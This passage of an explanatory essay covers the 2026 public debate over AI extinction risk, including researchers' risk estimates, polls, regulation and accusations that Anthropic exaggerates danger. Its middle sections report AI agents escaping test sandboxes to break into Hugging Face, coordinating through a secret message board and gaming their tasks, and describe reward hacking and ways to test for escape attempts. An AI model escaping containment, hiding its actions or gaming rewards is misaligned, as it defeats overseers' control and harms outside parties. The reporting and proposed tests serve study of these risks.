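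On Wednesday Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the OpenAI Foundation. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

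The first of Christiano's two reasons is that AI may soon do all the work of AI research. Better models would then produce more and better automated researchers, which would improve the models again. He thinks that if this loop is strong enough, six months of it could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI had predicted that the necessary capabilities might arrive within 18 months, while Christiano guessed several months to several years.

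His second reason is that developers train agents by rewarding them for results. An agent trained to maximize reward might learn to seek power, resist control and hide what it has done, if those things bring more reward. Researchers had long considered this possible in theory, and Christiano thought the summer's incidents had made it more than theoretical.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described Christiano as having long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and be made safe, which makes his change of mind sound larger than it was. In 2023 he already gave about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. He now put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, so he had mainly changed his view of when it might happen.

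Some of his peers were unhappy about the appointment. One researcher gave up membership of Constellation, a community of AI safety researchers, and wrote that ties to OpenAI had led people in the field, including Christiano and the researcher, to behave "in low-integrity ways". Others asked what the committee could do. It has the formal power to halt a model's release, but a commenter pointed out that most of the danger comes earlier, while a company trains a model and uses it internally. Christiano said that he owned no OpenAI shares, but acknowledged that he had signed the company's standard non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021 and had never said so publicly.

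The same week, Hinton told BBC Newsnight that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". He was agreeing with a figure already circulating, so his comment adds his authority to it but no new evidence.

News reports tended to run these statements together as one warning of extinction. They describe different events, with different deadlines:

| Speaker | What could happen | Chance | By when |
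|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | none given | the end of the decade |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | above 10% | within ten years |
| Marks | extinction or something similarly bad | none given | possibly the next few years |
| Christiano | permanent loss of control, after which "most people could die" | 4%, rising to 15% | one year, three years |
| Hinton | human extinction | 10% is "not unreasonable" | none in the quoted remark |

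Hubinger's ten-year period ends in 2036, well after Coxon's deadline, so his 10% doesn't apply to Coxon's date. When he called Coxon correct, he was confirming what people at the lab believe could happen. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) soon blurred this distinction by summarising Hubinger's figure as "over 10% this decade".

### Why this resignation spread

Reported audience figures differ mainly because the number kept rising. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported over 115 million views on 9 September, Forlini over 150 million on the 10th, and paddo 169 million on the 13th. An Associated Press report, carried by Fortune as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), said the posts had reached more than 100 million "people" overnight. But X counts views, and one person can account for several, so nobody outside X knows how many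 people saw the posts.

Earlier warnings had spread much less widely. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI over safety in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. paddo thinks the difference was that this time senior colleagues who still worked at the company confirmed the account in their replies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives more weight to timing. Americans had turned against data centres in February and March, and by September at least 71% opposed having one built near them, so the warning reached an audience that was already angry.

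Both explanations are plausible, and since Hubinger answered within hours, the view counts can't distinguish between them. Lichtenberg also cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the 169 million views are no reason to believe Coxon more than Sharma.

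### Marcus, Newport and the security experts

Gary Marcus, who knows of no realistic way for AI to kill all humans, had nonetheless called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products.

The blogger Sean Goedecke, who is undecided about the risk, describes some scenarios for extinction in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*. An AI system might design a plague, or several to release in quick succession, or it might start a nuclear war. Historical pandemics have killed up to 80% of the populations they struck, and he notes that many ended by luck, for example when the disease evolved into a milder strain. He writes that a determined AI could surely find some way to kill any survivors.

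That last step is an assertion, and Marcus's objection is strongest there. Goedecke answers that a government should adopt the same policies whether AI might kill 99% of people or all of them, and he is probably right. But Hubinger's claim was about all humans, and humanity may recover from a disaster that leaves tens of millions alive.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argued that the danger comes from one kind of program that companies could simply stop building. He started by defining an AI agent as an ordinary program that describes its goal and current situation to a language model, carries out whatever step the model suggests, and repeats. Millions of software developers use such agents every day. OpenAI had recently scanned tens of millions of records from coding agents and found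 no high-severity incidents.

According to Newport, the agents behind the summer's break-ins had four further features. Their operators gave them hacking tools. The language model had lost the guardrails that make it refuse dangerous requests. The program had few or no limits on which of the model's suggestions it would carry out. And the agents ran unsupervised for long periods, sometimes days, with instructions never to give up. He compares this to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could abandon such systems with almost no loss of revenue, and he suspects they persist because of a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence.

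This is the most practical of the sceptical replies, because a regulator could write rules about each of the four features. But Newport was guessing at what Hubinger meant, and he answered a milder claim than the one Hubinger made. Hubinger had written about superintelligence, which Newport doesn't believe language-model agents can reach on their own. Newport may also underestimate how much a lab would lose by stopping. Amodei says progress has been faster since the summer mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI, and agents that work for long stretches without help are likely to be a large part of that. A lab that gave them up alone might keep its customers this year and lose the race next year, which is the problem the July letter was meant to solve.

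Much of what had happened was familiar to security specialists. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall reports that Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, said the incidents so far had generally been security incidents. Dinaburg conceded that alignment looked much harder than his own work, but thought better security practice was a more attainable place to start. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was more worried. Existing defences assume human attackers, and she thought 10,000 agents working together would eventually find a way through.

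Anthropic changed its explanation of its own incidents in the same week. In July it had called them operational failures more than alignment failures, because its staff had mistakenly left the test systems connected to the internet. After finding a fourth case, it said that the faulty set-up had made the break-ins possible, but that the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to go ahead. If that is right, better security would have prevented these break-ins without removing the tendency behind them.

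Two US officials disagreed about how seriously to take Coxon's message. The Pentagon's Emil Michael dismissed it as part of a "doom loop", while David Sacks thought it serious enough to justify delaying Anthropic's share offering until someone had investigated "the claims of the whistleblower". It is hard to see what an investigator would have looked for, because Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He feared that it would have to do so later.

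### Was it marketing?

Critics said that Anthropic and OpenAI were exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favor them as the dominant companies. Coxon had anticipated this suspicion and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." The critics had some reason for it, because Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing an offering too.

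The accusation is weak in Coxon's own case. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their equity vests, and he left after four. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could gain if fear raises AI valuations. But he had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives and suggested a ban on its main activity.

Sceptics also found that the *Wall Street Journal* had published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts focused on AI policy had shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo takes this as evidence of a press embargo, which is normal for someone resigning with a public message. The timing shows that Coxon planned his publicity, but it is not evidence that Anthropic was involved.

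Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, though a reader of the first post might think he had watched the company for years. He was well placed to report what his colleagues said in private, but his work on pretraining gave him less authority on how likely extinction is.

Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic and presumably had an interest in its share price. Telling investors that the company had no plan for controlling its future product was unlikely to raise that price, and Sacks's demand showed the harm it could do. An investor might still have mainly concluded that the product was extraordinarily powerful. Goedecke replies that Eliezer Yudkowsky was publishing papers about superintelligence destroying humanity by 2008, long before either lab existed. This makes it very unlikely that anyone invented the fear for the share sale. It is harder to settle whether a company makes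 use of a sincere fear, and LeCun accused Amodei of something close to that a few weeks later.

### What 10% meant

Hubinger's number was a p(doom), a personal estimate of the kind AI researchers had shared for years. Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a technology with no precedent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Christiano described his own figures as "a way of stating my subjective beliefs" and of conveying roughly how big he thinks the problem is. He said he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

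The public heard something closer to an engineer's failure rate. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't yet know how to make it safe. Engineers can base a failure rate on thousands of flights and tests of parts, but there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate one.

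People who took the 10% for a measurement misunderstood it, but they were not wrong to be alarmed. A passenger who learned that the 10% was only the safety chief's honest guess would still get off the plane. Researchers who give such numbers mean them as a guide to action. The public's obvious next question is why the people building AI carry on, and Coxon had resigned over that question.

### Amodei's essay

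On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), which calls for slower improvement in what AI models can do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

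Amodei proposed three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step at once. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

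Coxon and Amodei agreed on much of the danger but differed over the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, said that Amodei was very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) also objects to Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to banking supervisors, who have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

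### Congress and the polls

The episode drew reactions from politicians in the United States and Britain. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Chris Van Hollen said the country needed to "pump the brakes" until it had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

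Work on the legislation had mostly begun before Coxon resigned. Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting his bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and supporters of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan oversight bill, used the resignation to promote it. Christiano's appointment and Amodei's essay were probably in preparation too, since both men cited the summer's events as their reasons. Coxon's posts brought all of this to a much bigger audience.

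Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill in September, and it has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). By then, Amodei had moved from general steps to principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles, including outside audits and a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own development.

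Opinion polls are a poor guide to what the episode changed, because the pollsters asked different questions. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 survey in which 53% of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely in a poll that ended on 3 June 2026. Only 6% of those voters ranked AI among their top two issues. Fear is unlikely to have halved in eight months, so differences in wording and respondents probably explain most of the gap.

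Afterwards, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. Someone who puts the risk at 1% might well share that concern without accepting the much stronger claim that "extinction is likely". The poll also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, barely changed from March.

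Liberals have become more worried about AI ending humanity since 2023, while conservatives' views have barely changed. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Much else happened in the three years between the surveys, including the whole backlash against data centres, so Coxon can't be responsible for much of the change.

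The September polls agree more closely on what to do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% chose slowing down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. When asked which worried them more, 52% named people using AI to harm humanity and 33% named AI agents acting on their own, which was the danger Coxon and Hubinger mainly had in mind.

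## The charge that Anthropic exaggerates danger for its own gain

Eleven months before Coxon resigned, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of scaring people to get regulation that would suit it. LeCun made a harsher version of the accusation in November 2026. Andrew Ng had said much the same about large AI companies in 2023, but his claim was hard to check because he named none of them. Sacks and LeCun named Anthropic, so readers can compare their accusations with what the company has done.

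### Clark's essay and Sacks's reply

Sacks was reacting to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay by Jack Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder and former technology journalist. Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. But people who look closely at today's AI, Clark wrote, find "true creatures", while others spend a lot of money to persuade them that it is only a tool.

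Clark supports his imagery by arguing that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, so they find out what a system can do by testing it afterwards. His example of what can go wrong is a boat in a video game, which he and Amodei wrote about at OpenAI in 2016. The program steering the boat earned points for running over a barrel, so it kept turning back to run over it again, hitting walls and catching fire, and never finished the race. Clark thinks a language model rewarded for being helpful has the same problem, since the reward only roughly matches what its makers want. He added that AI was already writing some of the code for its successors.

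The boat shows that a program can earn its reward while defeating the purpose of the task, but it is little evidence of how much harm a far more capable system would do in the same way. Clark's most alarming claim was that an AI system that helps to design its successor will "surely eventually" think for itself about how it might want to be designed. He conceded that today's systems don't do this, but said he could not rule out that a future one would want to. He also said that his argument didn't depend on whether AI is conscious, though his line "I am sure it is coming to life" was bound to make readers think it did.

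Clark asked for very little regulation. He wanted companies to listen to people's worries, and he wanted the public to force companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. But he also wrote that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could interpret as a plan.

On 14 October 2025, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company "principally responsible" for what he called a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

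Amodei gave a fuller answer a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). California's SB 53, the main state law that Anthropic had backed, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that Anthropic had no reason to damage start-ups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

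Anthropic's argument about start-ups is stronger than its critics'. The claim that it was mainly responsible for state regulation is also weak. Congress had considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Anthropic opposed, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and one company is very unlikely to have persuaded 99 senators. However, SB 53 was a smaller sacrifice than Amodei made it sound, because Anthropic was already publishing its own safety protocol.

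Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports Amodei's reply to Baker on X. Amodei wrote that whether regulation entrenches big companies "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading labs and favour smaller competitors. Sacks then compared an AI regulator to the state offices that issue driving licences, which Americans associate with long queues, and predicted that models would wait for approval while Chinese developers carried on.

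Kahn sided with Amodei and pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He conceded that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. His comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but restaurants don't need the billions of dollars of computing power that advanced AI does. Sacks's best argument didn't depend on Anthropic's motives. He said that Amodei considers the most advanced AI too powerful to distribute, while he himself considers it "too powerful to centralize".

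### LeCun's two accusations

LeCun was already attacking Amodei while working at Meta. He wrote on Threads that Amodei was a "doomer" who nevertheless kept working on AGI. To LeCun, this meant Amodei was either "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or thought so highly of himself that he trusted nobody else with the technology (The Decoder).

In the interview that Forlini published on 1 October 2026, LeCun chose the second explanation. He called Amodei "completely deluded" and later "crazy". He also called effective altruism "super toxic" and said that its followers inside the labs suffered from a "paranoia" that led them to make bad decisions. To tie Amodei to the movement, he noted that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Amodei denies being an effective altruist. He has probably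 heard the movement's arguments many times because of the marriage, but the marriage isn't evidence for or against them.

On 22 November LeCun returned to the first explanation, writing on X that since GPT-2, a language model from 2019, Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" to get open models outlawed and keep control for himself. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reports that LeCun added that effective altruism "basically owns Anthropic" and was a "messianic cult". Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before. Amodei had not answered by 25 November.

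LeCun was commenting on a video clip of Amodei warning Congress about open models. The hearing took place on 25 July 2023, as 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) notes, but a reader could easily have thought the clip was new.

The October and November accusations are in tension, because a deluded man believes in the danger he describes, while a man who hypes it to get control may not. LeCun could reconcile them by saying that Amodei talked himself into a fear that happens to suit him. Still, the two accusations predict different behaviour when the warnings cost Amodei money. We would expect him to keep giving them if he believes them and to stop if they are a tactic.

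Apart from what he said about Amodei's character, LeCun made claims about the rogue AI agents of summer 2026 and about who should be able to download powerful models.

### The Hugging Face breach as evidence

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents because they were "totally preventable". He said the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

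Others who did not share LeCun's quarrel with the labs made similar points. The day after OpenAI disclosed the breach, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quoted Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, as saying that the agent had "not gone rogue" and had basically cheated at its task. OpenAI's own report supports the complaint about oversight, since according to Fortune (2026) the company did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The company's remedies included tighter sandboxes and closer monitoring, roughly what LeCun would have recommended.

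Booth gives the opposing view, that the breach was a "warning shot" and the first real case of the loss of control researchers had long feared. OpenAI's report also tends to support this view. OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May, more than two months before the breach, and concluded that alignment had failed as much as security (CyberScoop). The agents had also coordinated the attack through a secret message board.

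OpenAI isn't a neutral judge of its own accident. It may find "our models were misaligned" easier to admit than "we were careless", and the first explanation also makes its models sound more formidable. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, so their analysis can't confirm what OpenAI reported about May.

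LeCun and Hinton describe the agents in surprisingly similar terms. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes Hinton as saying that the main concern of AI systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". Hinton considers this dangerous because a system may work out subgoals that nobody intended, including getting rid of people, while LeCun concludes that engineers should give better instructions and build better containment. But nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to break into another company. They found their own way to do well on a test, much like Clark's boat.

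An experiment would help to separate the two views. A lab could put similar agents in a well-built sandbox with a decoy opening that leads nowhere, and clearly tell half of them not to leave. If agents do what people ask, the instruction should stop nearly all attempts. If many of them try anyway, or hide that they are trying, the agents are at fault as well as the sandbox. The lab should then repeat the test with more capable models, because Hinton fears how this behavior will develop. It would need to count attempts as well as escapes, since a good sandbox can hold an agent that keeps looking for a way out.

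LeCun may be right about the sandboxes, but his argument also gives people a reason to worry. He told Forlini that many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity. If they can't contain today's agents, it isn't obvious why anyone should trust them with better ones. His answer is that AI improves gradually, so there will be time to learn. According to 박, he said in Seoul in October that developing AI is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards. But aircraft makers have to satisfy regulators before their planes carry passengers, and AI developers mostly face no equivalent requirement.

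### Open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Kimi K3

When OpenAI trained GPT-2 in February 2019, Amodei was a senior research leader there. The company released a smaller version but held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, saying that people might use it to mass-produce deceptive text. *New Scientist* wrote the next day that the fears were exaggerated. Researchers at Cornell later scored the models' output for credibility on a ten-point scale. According to 观察者网, the full model scored 6.91, and a version half its size that was already public scored 6.72.

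The 2019 warning about GPT-2 looks overdone now. That is a fair reason to discount Amodei's later forecasts somewhat, though the fear then was about fake news and had nothing to do with extinction. But GPT-2 is an odd choice for the start of a campaign to outlaw open models, because OpenAI released the full model that November. A staged release also gives researchers time to make comparisons like Cornell's.

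Amodei has made the same main argument since at least the 2023 hearing. A company that runs its own model can monitor how people use it, cut off a dangerous user and change the model's behavior. Once the company publishes the weights, he told the senators, "It's entirely out of your hands".

The dispute resumed in July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering action against such models. Nvidia organised a letter against restricting them, which 77 organisations signed, according to PPC Land. Google and OpenAI signed a few days later. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted that Anthropic was then the only frontier lab to have declined.

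On 27 July Amodei responded in a post on Anthropic's website. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote, and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asked instead for no sales of powerful chips to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He wouldn't sign the letter because it assumed that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he feared the reverse, because someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years.

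Masnick (2026), in the headline of *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, added that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". That is an exaggeration, but the same test could well affect open and closed models unequally. Suppose two equally capable models, one open and one closed, can both help someone make a pathogen. The closed model's developer can add filters and monitor users, so its model passes. The open model's developer can train it to refuse, but people who download it can remove that training, so it fails. Above some level of capability, Amodei's rule might therefore have much the same effect as the ban he says he doesn't want.

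He could reply that the rule would treat the models differently because one is more dangerous. LeCun said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. This is a good reply to worries about a chatbot on a company's servers, but a weaker one for a model that strangers can fine-tune again.

The letter and Amodei's post both contain testable predictions. Testers could measure how cheaply an outsider can strip the safeguards from an open model, and how much the stripped model adds to what an attacker could already do. The answers may differ between cyberattacks and biological attacks, because a software company can fix a flaw in days but nobody can vaccinate a country that fast. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, which might make open models safer and so narrow the disagreement.

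That would not resolve LeCun's larger concern. He wants anyone to be able to build AI assistants for their own language and values, and he compared restrictions on open models to the Ottoman Empire's ban on using the printing press for Arabic. A world where three or four companies decide what everyone's assistant says is worth avoiding, even if those companies are honest and their safety tests are sound.

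### Does the charge fit what Anthropic has done?

If Anthropic exaggerates danger for its own gain, the rules it supports should hurt its rivals more than they hurt Anthropic, and its warnings should help the company more than they harm it.

Some of the record fits this charge. All three of Amodei's measures would burden the Chinese developers whose cheap models compete with his. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so strict rules for such models would not directly burden it. It also talks about danger far more than its main rival. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a *Financial Times* count in which five of every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. Talking this way brings a company attention and a reputation for caution that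 some customers will pay for.

Other facts don't fit the charge well. A ban on American businesses using Chinese open models would have benefited Anthropic, but Amodei opposed it, writing that it would protect US AI companies from competition and do nothing about the risk of misuse. He risked little by opposing it, since most of the industry was already against it. Anthropic also says that it gave up significant revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control.

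Regulatory capture also needs a friendly government, and Anthropic has not had one. In December 2025 Amodei was in Washington trying to repair relations with the White House, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025). In June 2026 the administration temporarily barred foreigners from using the company's newest models. Critics told the *Financial Times* that Anthropic's own warnings had helped to bring this about. If so, the warnings have not worked well as a tactic for gain, since most of the world lost access to the company's best products.

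Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also hurt its business. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth $200 million, and Claude was running on classified networks. The two then fell out over military use of Claude, and by September 2026 they were in court and most of the classified work had gone elsewhere.

The direct loss of $100 million a year was small, about 1.4% of Anthropic's revenue at its October 2025 pace of $7 billion a year, and by August 2026 the pace was $65 billion. Anthropic wanted the government to write AI laws, so the government's hostility probably hurt the company more. The dispute is decent evidence that Anthropic will lose money and allies over a principle. But the principle concerned what soldiers may do with AI, so the dispute is weaker evidence that the company's leaders believe their warnings of extinction.

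Better evidence of sincerity comes from the staff. Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and Hubinger said publicly that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Neither seems like something a company would arrange as marketing. But the employees' sincerity doesn't show that the executives are sincere too, since executives could use a fear that their employees honestly hold.

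From the record, Anthropic seems to believe its warnings, though it tends to favor remedies it finds acceptable. The claim that Amodei invented or knowingly inflated the danger fits that record poorly. If governments take up his proposal to limit the pace of AI development, Anthropic will face a harder test, because critics could see whether it still wants a limit when it has to give up a lead.

### The same test for LeCun and Huang

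"Don't listen to CEOs," LeCun told Axios, arguing that they have a "vested interest" in making their products look powerful (Capacity). He also has an interest in talking those products down, because his company, AMI Labs, is betting on a rival design called "world models", which learn how their surroundings behave. He told an audience in Paris that there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models (French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*).

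He held these views before the company existed, though. In June 2023, when he worked at Meta, he was already calling fears of AI doom preposterous and language models a passing fad (Fortune, 2023). His defence of open models suited Meta, but calling language models a fad didn't help a company that was spending heavily on them.

LeCun also defended Anthropic's users when he could have kept quiet about a competitor's trouble, which suggests that he did not mainly want to hurt the company. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he condemned the June restrictions on foreigners and compared them, too, to banning the printing press.

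Jensen Huang does less well on this test, because his positions on open models, chip sales and the risk itself have all matched Nvidia's interests. He puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and has said of the AI leaders who warn of one that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Nvidia sells chips to the people who train and run open models, and Amodei wants to stop it selling powerful chips to China.

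## Attempts to disagree by agreed rules

Some people who disagree about AI risk have tried to find out why without speculating about each other's motives. The most thorough attempt is an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together under agreed rules to find and test the source of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, ran it in April and May 2023. Participants worked from a written definition of the catastrophe and had eight weeks, compared with the three minutes each speaker had for rebuttal at the Munk Debate that June.

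### The 2022 tournament

The project grew out of FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity between June and October 2022. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy on short-term questions about world events. According to Hadshar, the participants deliberated in four stages. FRI rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

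Hardly anyone changed their mind about AI. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

Readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for concern. The blogger Scott Alexander added that some of the "AI experts" might be people who build robot arms. FRI designed the 2023 project partly to test such objections.

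### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the fullest account of the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in Risk Analysis in December 2025. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and FRI expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%.

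Participants argued on an online forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks. Most of these calls had a moderator. Each person summarised the other's view, and then the two looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's mind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small change came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them citing the response of governments and the public to AI risk. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because of "a public statement by most of the leading figures", probably the extinction statement of 30 May.

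Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap: the groups had not understood each other, they expected different things to happen by 2030, they expected different things to happen in the long run, or they disagreed about broader questions than AI.

### Did they understand each other?

At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. When concerned participants summarised the sceptics, they mentioned the many steps that extinction would require, the difficulty of killing everyone and the shortage of real-world evidence, all of which the sceptics had listed themselves. The sceptics summarised the concerned participants about as well, citing fast progress, the unsolved problem of alignment and companies' incentives to be careless.

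This makes it unlikely that the sceptics were simply unfamiliar with the arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence "moderate" when they present it and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the researchers themselves judged how well the summaries matched, and a person can repeat an argument correctly without grasping why others find it convincing. Some participants still thought at the end that the other group misunderstood them.

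### How to score a crux

To test the second explanation, FRI and the participants collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of which would have answers by 2030, and made forecasts on the best of them. A crux's score is how much a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks that a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. The two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average out to the current one:

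0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If the average were anything else, the person would already have a reason to change their estimate today.

The score measures uncertainty as entropy, which for a probability p is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Entropy is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50%. With base-10 logarithms, an estimate of 25% has an entropy of 0.244. Entropy would drop to 0.101 if the event happened and rise to 0.264 if it didn't, for an average of 0.232. The crux removes about 5% of the person's uncertainty on average, whereas learning for certain whether the catastrophe would occur would remove all of it. The median concerned participant's best crux on the list also removed about 5%, and the median sceptic's removed about 9.5%.

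A question about a dramatic event can score badly if people think the event very unlikely. The median sceptic's risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large numbers of people in two separate events, the second worse than the first. But the sceptics gave this only about a 0.2% chance by 2030, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

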